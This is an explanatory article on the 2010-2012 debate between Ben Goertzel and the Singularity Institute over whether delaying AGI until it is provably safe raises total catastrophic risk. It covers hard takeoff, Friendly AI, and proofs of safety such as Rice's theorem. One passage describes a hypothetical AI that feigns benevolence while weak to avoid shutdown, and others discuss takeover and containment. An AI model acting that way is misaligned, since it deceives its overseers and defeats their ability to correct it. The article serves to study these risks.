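# The argument that delaying AGI until it is provably safe raises total catastrophic risk

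## The Singularity Institute and its critics around 2010

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can reason and learn across most domains at or above human level. Some people hold that nobody should build AGI until researchers have proved mathematically that it will be safe. Others argue that such a delay raises total catastrophic risk. They doubt that anyone can produce the proof, and they say that other dangers, which AGI might help contain, grow while humanity waits.

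Catastrophic risk here means the chance of disaster on a global scale. Existential risk means only the chance of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one, since the survivors could rebuild.

The argument took shape around 2010 in a dispute between the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and people in and around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian nonprofit. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

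### The Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. The founders gave its purpose on early tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. According to MIRI (2024), the original goal was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the Institute, which critics would later accuse of standing in AGI's way, turned to the problem of making such a system safe.

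By 2010 the Singularity Institute was better at gathering people than at producing technical results. Its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, drew about 1,000 people, and the institute had launched LessWrong, a community blog on reasoning and AI with more than 100,000 visitors a month. Its research staff was tiny. The institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) lists two more full-time researchers among the things it could afford if annual fundraising grew by $500,000.

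### Friendly AI and the fear of a single mistake

"Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that reliably acts for human benefit. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly" to mean benevolent and set out to describe the design features that would produce a benevolent mind. By the end of the decade the emphasis had moved to stability. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, wanted an AI whose benevolent motives would survive its attempts to improve itself, possibly through a million changes to its code without a catastrophic error.

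The Singularity Institute's researchers thought they might obtain strong guarantees about what an AI was trying to do, though not about how its efforts would turn out. Nobody could have shown by inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might have shown that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones. Whether even this kind of guarantee is possible became one of the main points of dispute with Goertzel. The researchers also expected a well-made AI to want to keep its motives, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed. The hard part was therefore choosing the right motives at the start. Human values are too complicated for anyone to write down as a list of rules, so the AI might have to learn them by watching people, asking questions or even scanning brains.

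The Institute's argument that the start mattered so much began with an idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1959 that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an explosion. If the process continued to its end, it would produce superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly all domains. A hard takeoff is a version of this process that happens too fast for people to step in and correct it.

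Yudkowsky and colleagues saw two opposing forces. Every improvement makes an AI better at finding further improvements, but the easiest improvements come first, so the returns may shrink. They expected the first force to outweigh the second. If the missing ingredient for powerful AI was software, then by the time somebody found it there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies at high speed. They also saw no reason to treat human intelligence as a natural ceiling, since humans are merely the first species clever enough to build a technological civilization, and "possibly" the dumbest that could. These arguments favor a fast takeoff, but Yudkowsky and colleagues did not estimate its speed or probability, and they conceded that nobody could be confident of human-level AI arriving within a few decades.

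Speed alone would do no harm if the resulting AI wished people well, but the Institute thought that by default it would not. Its researchers worried that the AI would be indifferent to people, and dismissed the robot rebellion of science fiction. A superintelligence with other goals would have other uses for the energy and materials that people need to live. It might take all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and people would die as a side effect. The Institute's supporters argued that engineers could in principle build an enormous range of minds and that most of these would not care about humans at all, so a project that did not aim very precisely at a friendly mind would almost certainly fail to build one.

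In a further step of the argument, an unfriendly AI that understood its situation might pretend to be benevolent while it was weak, since its makers would shut it down if they saw its real aims. Many designs could therefore pass every early test and still prove lethal later. The first mistake looked final because engineers would not survive to learn from it.

### What the Institute planned to do

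Around 2010, the Singularity Institute mainly promoted the development of Friendly AI rather than campaigning for a worldwide halt to AI research. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had suggested in 2000 that governments should regulate and restrict dangerous new technologies, including AI. Yudkowsky and colleagues replied that a well-designed AI could bring benefits as large as the dangers, such as helping to eradicate diseases and avert long-term nuclear risks. They thought the appeal of these benefits, along with the competitive advantage AI would give, would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce.

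The Singularity Institute planned to work on theory before building an AI. On its *Research Areas* page (2011), which survives in a copy that a blogger posted that April, "Phase I" consists mostly of theoretical research and tools, and the design and implementation of an actual system falls "primarily" in Phase II. The Strategic Plan, dated August 2011, has the same priorities. Its first core strategy is to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, and the other two are to recruit people and money and to run the organization better. The plan proposes no moratorium and sets aside no staff or budget for building an AI.

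Yudkowsky was nonetheless serious about the second phase. In a talk that went online in 2011, he described his job as working out how to build a Friendly AI and then building it, because, he said, somebody had to. In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, by then executive director, explained that he and Yudkowsky had compromised on bylaws under which the organization would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary", implement a smarter-than-human intelligence itself. Muehlhauser hoped that this last step would never be necessary, and he acknowledged that few people thought a nonprofit had much chance of building such an intelligence first.

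In late 2025, people who had known or argued with the Institute for years revisited its early plans. One of its oldest critics contended that the plan to build a world-altering Friendly AI was a poor bet even given what was known at the time, because a small team working fast and in secret would struggle to catch its own errors. The critic first called it a plan to "take over the world" but softened the phrase after objections. Others, who had spent long periods among MIRI's researchers, remembered a group trying to solve a research problem and prepared to abandon any design it could not show to be safe. The documents from around 2010 support a view between these two. The Institute did want to build a Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky was the most committed to doing so, but in practice it worked on theory, outreach and fundraising.

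The Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, today calls for a stop to all AI development until researchers have solved the problem of aligning it with human interests, but in 2010 it expected that somebody would eventually build AGI and wanted a safe design to be ready in time. It pressed other people to hold off on their projects, including one led by a man who had recently been its Director of Research.

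### Other dangers, and an older version of the argument

AI was one of several feared technologies. Another was molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that would build things atom by atom and might copy themselves. In the worst case, they would multiply out of control and break down living things for raw material faster than anyone could stop them. Engineered pathogens were closer to existing science. Someone might design a virus that spread as easily as influenza and killed most of the people it infected, and it could circle the globe before anyone had a vaccine.

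The idea that humanity might need AI to deal with dangers like these predates the quarrel of 2010. Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced it back to the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but that people have very little choice about pressing on with them. Sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve or a large asteroid will hit the earth, he argued, and a bigger and more competent culture stands a better chance of coping. Moravec's examples were natural events, which come slowly and regardless of what people do, whereas Goertzel worried about dangers that humans were creating, which makes his version more urgent.

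### Goertzel and the comments on his project

Goertzel was one of the Institute's advisers, spoke at its summits and served on the board of the transhumanist organization Humanity+ with the Institute's president, Michael Vassar. According to the Timelines chronology, he became the Institute's Director of Research in 2007. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County's page about him, UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, lists that title along with his jobs as head of Novamente, which worked on intelligent characters for games and virtual worlds, and of the bioinformatics firm Biomind.

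Goertzel's title suggested a larger role than he had. The only research he ever directed for the Institute was OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI on software that Novamente had developed. The Institute and Novamente together provided its seed money in 2008. The Institute lost interest in OpenCog after Vassar took over the leadership in 2009, and Goertzel gave up the post in 2010. He stayed on as an adviser, apparently without bitterness.

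In a blog post on 10 October 2010, *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly*, Goertzel (2010) estimated that a team of 33 people with about $5 million a year could produce an "AGI toddler" in roughly five years. This would be a system with the general abilities of a small child, in a virtual world or a robot body, that researchers could then teach, study and build on. He put the total cost at $25 million in the United States, and perhaps $10 million if much of the work went abroad.

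He had hoped for donors, but many of the replies were about the end of the world. One anonymous reader was glad he lacked funds, because nobody had solved the Friendly AI problem and a self-improving system would only bring the end closer. Another told him that humanity had to get AGI "exactly right for the very first time" or lose the future. This reader might have tolerated some building, provided that nobody ran the finished system before the theory was complete. A later commenter, apparently the same person, hoped he would change his mind or fail.

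Goertzel asked for a rigorous argument. Readers sent him to Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong, but he found that they stated the conclusion and put off the argument for it. He wrote that he had also asked Yudkowsky, Vassar and the Institute's Anna Salamon in person and had never received an answer that satisfied him. He was not always fair to the Institute. He blamed much of the alarm on science-fiction films, though when a reader protested he conceded that the Institute's people were trying to think seriously.

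Despite their tone, both sides wanted a benevolent AGI and thought humanity was in danger without one. Goertzel wrote in the thread that without a beneficial "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity, some other technology would wreck it first. The reader who wanted a complete theory before anyone ran an AGI quoted this remark and expressed "complete agreement" with it. The two disagreed about whether people could safely learn to make a benevolent AGI by building early versions of one, and about how long the world could wait for a theory.

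Over the next two weeks people wrote to Goertzel asking him to set out his view of the Institute properly. He had also received more hostile messages, including one from a commenter, probably with no direct connection to the Institute, who compared developing AGI without complete certainty of safety to committing the Holocaust. On 29 October he replied with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel 2010). The "Scary Idea" was his name for the claim that AGI built without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AGI could do so in the worst case, and he praised much of the Institute's work. But he thought the claim was unproven, and listed the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as others who knew the Institute's views well and did not accept it. He wrote that it would be "an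 extremely bad idea" to avoid actively developing AGI because of such speculative fears.

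## The argument, premise by premise

Goertzel had asked the Singularity Institute's supporters for an argument and had not found one he could answer, so in his post of 29 October he wrote one for them. He explained that he was summarizing, in his own words, things he had often heard and read, and that he was quoting nobody. The Scary Idea as he reconstructed it rests on four beliefs:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
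- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could drift quickly into something with little respect for them.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably friendly design will very probably end in a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

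Goertzel thought the Scary Idea made sense if one accepted these beliefs, but he did not. He objected least to the belief about random minds, which he found reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that restrains a mind from crushing others. He doubted that human values are fragile, since they have changed throughout history and already come in many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely until some system had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He had no strong sense of the probable outcome of a takeoff that began with an AGI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so, and he thought researchers would have to find out by experimenting with early systems.

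Goertzel's reply about values is the weakest of these. A reader in the LessWrong thread about the post pointed out that the main difficulty is getting human values into a machine at all, which most AGI programmers seem to underestimate. The variety of human moralities has little bearing on that, because all of them have run on human brains, and a programmer's approximation might fall well outside their range. Goertzel partly conceded the point later in his post, when he called human value nebulous and ever-shifting and doubted that anyone could turn it into a precise goal.

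Goertzel proposed experiments rather than theory alone. Researchers would build early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot butlers. They would study how these systems think and how they behave ethically, and work toward a theory of both. Humanity would then decide together what to do next, which might be to build a superhuman AI, pause AGI development because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. Goertzel could therefore imagine stopping at that stage, but he objected to stopping in 2010, given what people knew then.

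The plan is safe only if the early systems do not take off, and Goertzel admitted that anyone who held the Scary Idea would see a big problem there. Programmers in the LessWrong thread said that untested code nearly always has bugs, but running an AGI to test it might set off the event people feared. One skeptic found it implausible that people could build an intelligent machine but not a test harness to hold it. Goertzel relied on his expectation that the dangerous level lies far above a toddler's. He did not address the Institute's worry that a weak AI might behave well only because it was weak, in which case experiments on toddler-level systems would reveal little about more capable ones.

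He was more afraid of people, since "nasty humans" might use early AGIs for mass destruction or rush to build a superhuman one. One commenter had always counted this danger as part of the Scary Idea, reasoning that someone will always go ahead when everyone else holds back. Another replied that the two fears call for different precautions. If AGI is dangerous in the wrong hands, its makers can control who uses it, but that doesn't help if AGI might destroy the world just by existing.

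Only a few sentences of the post concern AGI as a protection against other dangers. Goertzel listed such protection among AGI's possible benefits, and he thought that nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) could each wipe out humanity too. He wrote that unaided human minds "may well be unable" to cope with the risks that their technology is creating. He suspected that the best hope of surviving the century was to build advanced AGIs, which would cure diseases, keep malicious people from doing destructive things and develop nanotechnology, even though it was one of the dangers he wanted AGI to guard against. Apart from the Nanny, he did not explain how an AGI would avert any particular disaster, and he did not estimate how likely any disaster was.

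### The argument in six steps

The version below arranges Goertzel's thoughts into an argument that delay raises total risk, which he never did himself. Each step includes a note on how far his text supports it.

1. Nobody can prove in advance that a practical AGI is safe. Goertzel came close to this. He very much doubted that anyone could produce such a proof, except for a design that needed far too much computing power to run. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, also thought a guarantee unlikely, though they denied that the only alternatives were to throttle AGI development or to plunge ahead recklessly.
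2. A rule against building AGI without a proof therefore stops careful developers. Goertzel wrote that anyone who fully accepted the Scary Idea should neither work on practical AGI projects nor publish theories of how to build AGI. The claim that the people who obeyed would be the careful ones is supplied here.
3. Other dangers grow while those developers wait. He wrote that other dangerous technologies were "currently under active development". It is a natural inference, but still an inference, that the danger mounts with each year of waiting.
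4. AGI would reduce those dangers. This is the passage about the best hope of survival, which he offered as a suspicion.
5. AGI built without a proof is not very likely to be fatal. Goertzel wrote something weaker: that nobody had given a good argument for thinking it likely.
6. Delay therefore raises the total risk of catastrophe. This conclusion is supplied. Goertzel did call it an extremely bad idea to hold off from AGI because of speculative fears, but survival was only one of his reasons.

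Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without estimates of how large the risks are. If the other dangers grow slowly, or if AGI would reduce them only a little, launching an unproven AGI could add more risk than it removes.

Three days after Goertzel's post, a LessWrong user came closer to stating the conclusion. In a footnote to *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010), the user asked whether too much caution could itself be an existential risk, and a larger one than the danger it was meant to avoid. A civilization that refused to try anything until it was proven safe might develop so slowly that a natural disaster destroyed it first. A commenter in the thread about Goertzel's post recalled that the user rwallace had already argued in 2009 that humanity's course did not look stable in the long run, so fast innovation might be the only thing preventing extinction.

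### Three complaints about delay

Goertzel objected to delay on three different grounds without separating them. He thought that delay would leave humanity exposed to other dangerous technologies, that people AGI could have cured would die, and that AGI would be built anyway, perhaps by someone careless.

He took his slogan from the complaint about people dying. In answer to the Holocaust comparison, he wrote that refusing to build AGI was closer to "killing my grandma". Deaths from disease and old age are a serious harm of delay, but they would happen even in a world with no danger of catastrophe, so they cannot show that delay raises catastrophic risk. He also wrote that advanced AGI would "surely" help to cure diseases, after a whole post of doubts about what it would be like.

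Goertzel implied that delay favors careless builders when he called AGI near-inevitable and urged people to develop it responsibly. Commenters on the LessWrong thread made the argument explicit. One described risk as a U-shaped function of rigor, since too little rigor ensures disaster and too much ensures that a less rigorous project finishes first. Another suggested building AGIs of limited ability, preventing them from improving themselves, and using them to work on the safety proof. This commenter thought that would be safer than building no AGI until there was a proof, because the project would have a better chance of keeping a year's lead over reckless rivals. These arguments concern the danger from AGI itself, so they don't depend on risks from nanotechnology or engineered viruses.

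The claim that AGI is nearly inevitable also fits badly with the claim that delaying it would prolong the danger from other technologies. If AGI is nearly inevitable, a demand for proof will not postpone it for long, and the world will not spend long without its protection. If the demand does postpone AGI for decades, it must have restrained the careless developers as well. Both claims could be partly true, but they can't both hold in their strongest form. For example, careful developers might stop while careless ones took an extra ten years to build AGI.

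### How much depends on the danger of AGI itself

The most important premise is that AGI launched without a proof of safety is not very likely to be fatal. Suppose, for illustration, that other dangers have a 1% chance each year of ending the human race, that a successful AGI would remove them, and that waiting long enough would produce a perfectly safe AGI. If an AGI launched today had a 10% chance of killing everyone, waiting about ten and a half years would carry the same risk of extinction as launching now. If the chance were 95%, which is one reading of "highly likely", the risks would be equal only after a wait of almost 300 years. In that case, waiting would be the better choice for centuries, even if nanotechnology were a serious threat and AGI an excellent protection against it.

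Goertzel accepted that his project depended on this premise. In early 2012 he had a written exchange with Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, published as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). Goertzel wrote that he would stop and do something else if someone gave him a rational argument that his work would most probably destroy humanity. He did not say he would first weigh that risk against the danger from nanotechnology.

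But the lack of a good argument that AGI is deadly does not make AGI safe. In a comment under *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, Goertzel predicted that a careful formal treatment would leave the probabilities extremely broad, so nobody could confidently say that AGI without a provably friendly design would almost certainly end badly, or that it almost certainly would not. He thought this would support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency. His position is sensible, but it also weakens the case that delay raises total risk, because that case requires some confidence that AGI is less dangerous than the threats it would remove.

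Another commenter there defended the Holocaust comparison on the ground that even a 0.1% chance of killing every human alive is morally equivalent to killing 6.5 million people for certain. Someone replied that if the same AGI also had a 0.2% chance of saving all of humanity, whoever refused to start it would bear the guilt. A third person objected that this no longer holds if more work could improve the odds, which is the basic case for delay. A general appeal to caution cannot settle the matter, because both launching and waiting might end in extinction.

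### Whether anyone had written the argument down

Much depended on whether unproven AGI was likely to be fatal, so Goertzel's complaint that nobody had argued the point properly was serious. The LessWrong thread gave it some support. One reader found it odd that Goertzel had needed to construct the argument himself, since his version matched what the reader had been finding on the site. Others asked for a link to a single well-structured argument and were given a 44-page paper by Yudkowsky on AI and global risk and a blog post titled *What I Think, If Not Why*. One reader looked for the argument in the paper, could not find it, and by Halloween had concluded that the document they were asking for did not exist.

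*What I would like the SIAI to publish* asked the Singularity Institute to state its probabilities and explain how it reached them, compare AI with other existential risks, and analyze the possible harm from slowing AI research. One commenter replied that no data existed, so any numbers would be rough guesses that would only give opponents something to attack. Another said that, in their professional opinion, such a paper would not be useful, and invited the poster to write it.

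In 2012 Goertzel told Muehlhauser that Michael Anissimov, a long-time member of the Institute's staff, had promised him a rigorous argument after the 2010 post but had not delivered it. He would have accepted a non-mathematical argument set out step by step, like the one in the philosopher David Chalmers's recent paper on the singularity. Muehlhauser replied that he had "the same complaint" and wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written such a paper ten years earlier. He offered a new paper he had written with Anna Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Goertzel mostly agreed with it, but objected that its main warning, that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, was almost obvious.

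He said the Institute's people went much further in conversation. In 2010 Salamon gave a guest lecture to a class he and his father taught at Rutgers University. He recalled her telling the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was "almost sure" to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she answered that a random mind would almost certainly be unfriendly. He replied that nobody proposed to build one. He wanted to build a mind with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it with care and bring it into society. He said she fell back on the point that some risk remained and the stakes were high. This is only his account, and Muehlhauser sympathized on the condition that it was accurate.

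Goertzel asked the Institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser's response fell between the last two. He said publicly that the idea was common at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He also planned to work through the arguments and write up the case for whatever he ended up believing. Goertzel had been right about the lack of a rigorous published argument, though the idea could still be true.

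Later that month Kaj Sotala, who was also working for the Institute, posted a draft titled *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* (2012). He called Goertzel's complaint valid and considered the harder case, an AGI with a friendly-looking goal system and a human-like architecture whose makers raise it with care. He argued that people will eventually lose control of such a system, so the outcome depends on its goals, which in turn depend on its concepts. Human concepts are vague, and people cannot fully define them. An AGI without human instincts would probably learn them slightly wrong, and a powerful one would exploit the difference. Its own concepts would be too opaque for anyone to check. Sotala concluded that there was still "a very large chance" of an unfriendly mind.

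One critic asked why a machine far cleverer than people would fail to work out what its makers meant. Sotala replied that an AGI is its programming, and has no reason to interpret that programming in line with its makers' wishes. People do not stop being hungry because they have learned what evolution was trying to achieve. This is a good reply to the idea that a machine will follow people's wishes if it understands them, but it does not show that makers who tried to give a machine those wishes would fail. That depends on how much small errors matter, and Sotala, who called the draft informal, mostly asserted that they would be catastrophic. The critic later pointed out that Google Maps finds the right McDonald's without sharing anybody's concepts. Sotala wrote that he had not had time to answer because the Institute was keeping him busy with other work.

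Muehlhauser and Goertzel ended *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) without agreeing. Muehlhauser maintained that a superhuman AGI would almost certainly pursue something other than what humans want. Goertzel answered that the Institute's reasoning supported only the claim that superhuman AGI "might plausibly" kill everyone. He applied the same standard to his own system, OpenCog. He had a strong intuition that it would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could fully argue only that this seemed plausible.

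### Who else shared the premises

In the same months, Muehlhauser held similar exchanges with two other researchers. Both accepted a list of statements that he and Goertzel had agreed on first, including that powerful technologies have put humanity on a risky course and that AGI is a potential existential risk.

Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, shared Goertzel's view that nobody can guarantee safety. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), he argued that any real AGI must adapt, so its goals will change with its experience, and that even one with good goals could do harm through ignorance. He thought researchers could not design a safe AGI, just as parents cannot promise that their babies will never become criminals. Researchers would instead have to learn how to educate AGIs by working with "baby AGIs". He also thought that nobody had the evidence to ask other researchers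 to slow down, and that banning research because of imaginary risks harms humanity as much as risky research does. Muehlhauser asked whether he would say the same about experiments that made the H5N1 bird flu virus more dangerous, but Wang did not address the comparison.

Wang never claimed that AGI would protect people from other technologies. Without that claim, his position is open to the objection that the impossibility of proving AGI safe is as good a reason never to build it as to build it without proof. A reader of the dialogue remarked that people are bad at raising children, and that if raising an AGI is similar but less predictable, it sounds like a terrible thing to attempt.

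Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, agreed with Goertzel more about the benefits of AI than about the danger. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), he wrote that AI could help against poverty, disease and aging, which was a reason to speed it up. But he thought AI that arrived before people had solved its technical and political problems would be "a disaster". His greatest fear was an AI that understood its rich and powerful masters perfectly and dominated everyone else on their behalf. He recommended speeding up work on safety and politics, and not trying to slow AI down, because he thought slowing it was impossible. If he had thought it possible, his premises would have given him a strong reason to support it.

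Goertzel had also claimed that Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil did not accept the Scary Idea, but he quoted none of them. He was probably right about Kurzweil. Hibbard, who thought AI was dangerous, complained that Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* seriously underestimated the risks.

Hanson gave his own view in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He was skeptical that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month, and he doubted that a provably friendly design would do much to restrain it if it did. Yet he expected machines to make up most future intelligence, economic growth to speed up suddenly, and competition to produce creatures whose values people would dislike. In that sense, he thought a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI was likely. He did not mean extinction, and he found the prospect acceptable, if not ideal, since people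 today have also drifted from their ancestors' values. Hanson therefore rejected the Scary Idea, but he did not share Goertzel's hope that careful teaching would make AGI benevolent.

Bostrom's position is the hardest to place. When a LessWrong reader asked for a source, another offered an essay in which Bostrom urges caution about superintelligence, but Goertzel urged caution too. A commenter under *What I would like the SIAI to publish* recalled that Bostrom put the risk of existential catastrophe at around 20% if people developed AI by 2100. If that second-hand figure is right, he thought the risk was serious but did not think disaster highly likely. By 2012 Muehlhauser was citing Bostrom against Goertzel. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any goal, and that a superintelligence concerned only with the digits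 of pi would probably be easier to build than one that cared about human welfare. Goertzel replied that what is possible in principle hardly matters, and that in practice a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to keep such a stupid goal.

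## Whether safety can be proved in advance

The argument for speed starts from the premise that nobody can prove a practical AGI safe before running it. Goertzel complained that people who demanded a proof rarely explained what "provably" meant. They might have meant any of three things:

- Certainty about the world: the AGI will never cause a catastrophe, whatever happens.
- A theorem that holds under stated assumptions: if the hardware works as specified and the designers have described the AGI's surroundings correctly, the AGI will always have some property that they have written down in mathematical form.
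- A bound on risk: given a model of the world and the evidence for it, the chance of catastrophe is below some figure, such as one in a million.

Nobody can be certain that an AGI will never cause a catastrophe, just as nobody can be certain that a bridge will never fall, but a mathematical proof can help put an upper bound on the risk. Suppose designers have proved that their AGI will always have a certain property. A catastrophe can then happen only if an assumption is false, the proof contains a mistake, or the AGI has the property and causes a catastrophe anyway because the designers chose the wrong property. The total risk is at most the sum of these three probabilities. If each were 1%, the risk would be at most 3%, which might be much lower than the risk from an AGI with no such proof.

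The commenter who had compared building AGI without complete certainty to the Holocaust was asking for certainty about the world. Goertzel suggested a more sensible reading of provable safety, in which safety follows from mathematical arguments together with assumptions that "some responsible party" finds reasonable. He wondered whether this party would be most scientists or the Singularity Institute itself. But he still sometimes argued against the demand for certainty, writing that no formal proof can rule out that aliens are waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before they swoop down and eat everyone. This is true, but people who built an AGI without a proof would face the same risk. Yudkowsky wanted a theorem about the AI's goals, and a bound on the risk from things that no theorem can exclude, such as faulty chips.

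### Legg's failed proof

In his 2006 blog post *Friendly AI is Bunk*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote that the only serious way to deal with the safety problem was to define friendliness mathematically and prove that certain designs would always remain friendly. He thought nobody had come close to doing this, suspected that nobody ever would, and called the idea "an impossible dream" (quoted in Yampolskiy 2022, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*).

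Legg also sketched a proof that a powerful AI cannot be proved safe, but the sketch did not hold up, according to Nintil's 2016 blog essay *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*. A commenter there reconstructed the reasoning as follows. To prove that an AI is both powerful and safe, one must prove that it is powerful. Kurt Gödel showed that any sufficiently rich set of axioms cannot prove some true statements, and statements about how powerful an AI is would be among them.

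Legg's doctoral thesis proves a theorem of this kind about programs that predict sequences of digits. For any prediction program, one can write a second program that runs it and, at each step, prints a digit other than the one it predicted. The second program is barely longer than the first, and the predictor gets every digit wrong. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must therefore be at least about that complex itself, where complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence or makes the predictions.

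The other half of the theorem is that, from a fixed set of axioms, nobody can prove that a particular object is more complex than a certain limit. If such proofs existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the object, which supposedly needs a long program. So very powerful predictors exist, but above the limit nobody can prove that a particular program is one of them.

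The Nintil essay took Legg's theorem as a sign that the first superintelligence would appear by luck rather than careful design, and suggested that a similar proof might rule out provably Friendly AI. But the theorem concerns power, and a commenter pointed out that a proof could take the AI's power as given and show that, if the system is powerful, it is safe. Proving that an AGI will not do some particular thing does not require proving that it is highly intelligent. A note added later to the essay expresses more optimism about Friendly AI.

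### Goertzel's objections and GOLEM

A proof in computation theory concerns a mathematical computer, whereas an AGI would run on a physical one. Goertzel pointed out that people's understanding of physics sometimes changes radically, and a proof that relied on today's physics might become irrelevant after the next revision. This is a small worry for ordinary machines, which kept working after relativity and quantum mechanics were discovered. It is more serious for a superintelligence, which might discover physical effects unknown to its designers and use them to get around a restriction they thought they had proved would hold.

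Goertzel's objection about goals is harder to answer. Even if someone proved that an AGI of a certain design would always pursue a goal G, nobody knows how to turn the everyday notion of safety into G. He thought people grasp human values mostly through experience and empathy, not as explicit rules. An AGI would probably have to learn them by living among people, and he saw little hope of guaranteeing the result.

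Goertzel then set these worries aside and asked whether anyone could prove, given reasonable assumptions about physics and the environment, that an AGI would never drift far from its initial goal. The one exception he allowed was his own GOLEM (Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture), which would take too much computation to run. GOLEM is a shell around another AI. It searches for better versions of that AI's program, predicts how well each would serve the original goal, and installs a new version only if it scores better. Goertzel called GOLEM "horribly computationally inefficient" beside OpenCog, the system he was actually building. He also called it only a possible path to provably safe AGI, so it doesn't show that anyone has proved an AGI safe.

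Ben Goertzel concluded from GOLEM, neuroscience and his work on OpenCog that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. But unpredictable programs can have provable properties. Some sorting programs make random choices, so nobody can predict their steps, yet programmers can prove that the list always ends up in order. Sorted order is easy to define, though, and nobody has such a definition for safety.

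In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt described three obstacles to proving in advance that an AGI is safe, and argued that they might be insurmountable. A proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would need a formal definition of friendliness, although moral philosophers have long tried and failed to formalize human morality. Unless the proof held in every possible environment, it would also need a formal model of the physical world, which is extremely complicated and for which physicists have no complete and consistent theory. They added that they would love to be proved wrong.

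These three obstacles are reasons to expect that proving safety in advance will be very difficult, but they don't show that it is impossible. Even someone who overcame all three and proved a theorem about a system's safety couldn't be certain that the system would be safe in the real world.

### Rice's theorem

Some critics claim to have a proof from computer science that AI can't be shown to be safe in advance. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If a perfect checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so a perfect checker can't exist.

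In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every nontrivial property of what programs do. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others do not, and it must concern a program's behavior and not, for example, the length of its code. Harmlessness is such a property. Suppose that somebody has a harmlessness checker that is right about every program. Take any program P and build a new program around it in two stages. The new program first runs P internally, with no effect on the outside world. If P ever stops, the new program goes on to do something harmful. If P runs forever, the new program never reaches the harmful stage, so it is harmless. Anyone who ran the harmlessness checker on the new program would therefore learn whether P stops. Since no program can find this out for every P, no perfect harmlessness checker can exist. (If doing nothing counted as harmful, the same argument would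 work with a harmless second stage.)

A LessWrong post, *Design implement and verify*, applies the same construction to a calculator. The calculator adds two numbers correctly unless some other program stops within a certain number of steps, in which case its answer is one too low. It is correct only if the other program runs forever, so nobody can write a checker that recognizes every correct calculator. People still build calculators and prove that they work, because programmers don't make addition depend on whether an unrelated program stops.

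*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, replies to a paper that used computability theory to argue that superintelligent AI cannot be controlled. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have even proved that a whole operating system meets its specification, which they can do because they choose the program. An AI designer can use a checker that rejects any program it cannot verify. The checker will reject some harmless programs, but if it never accepts a harmful one, the designer needs to find only one useful program that passes.

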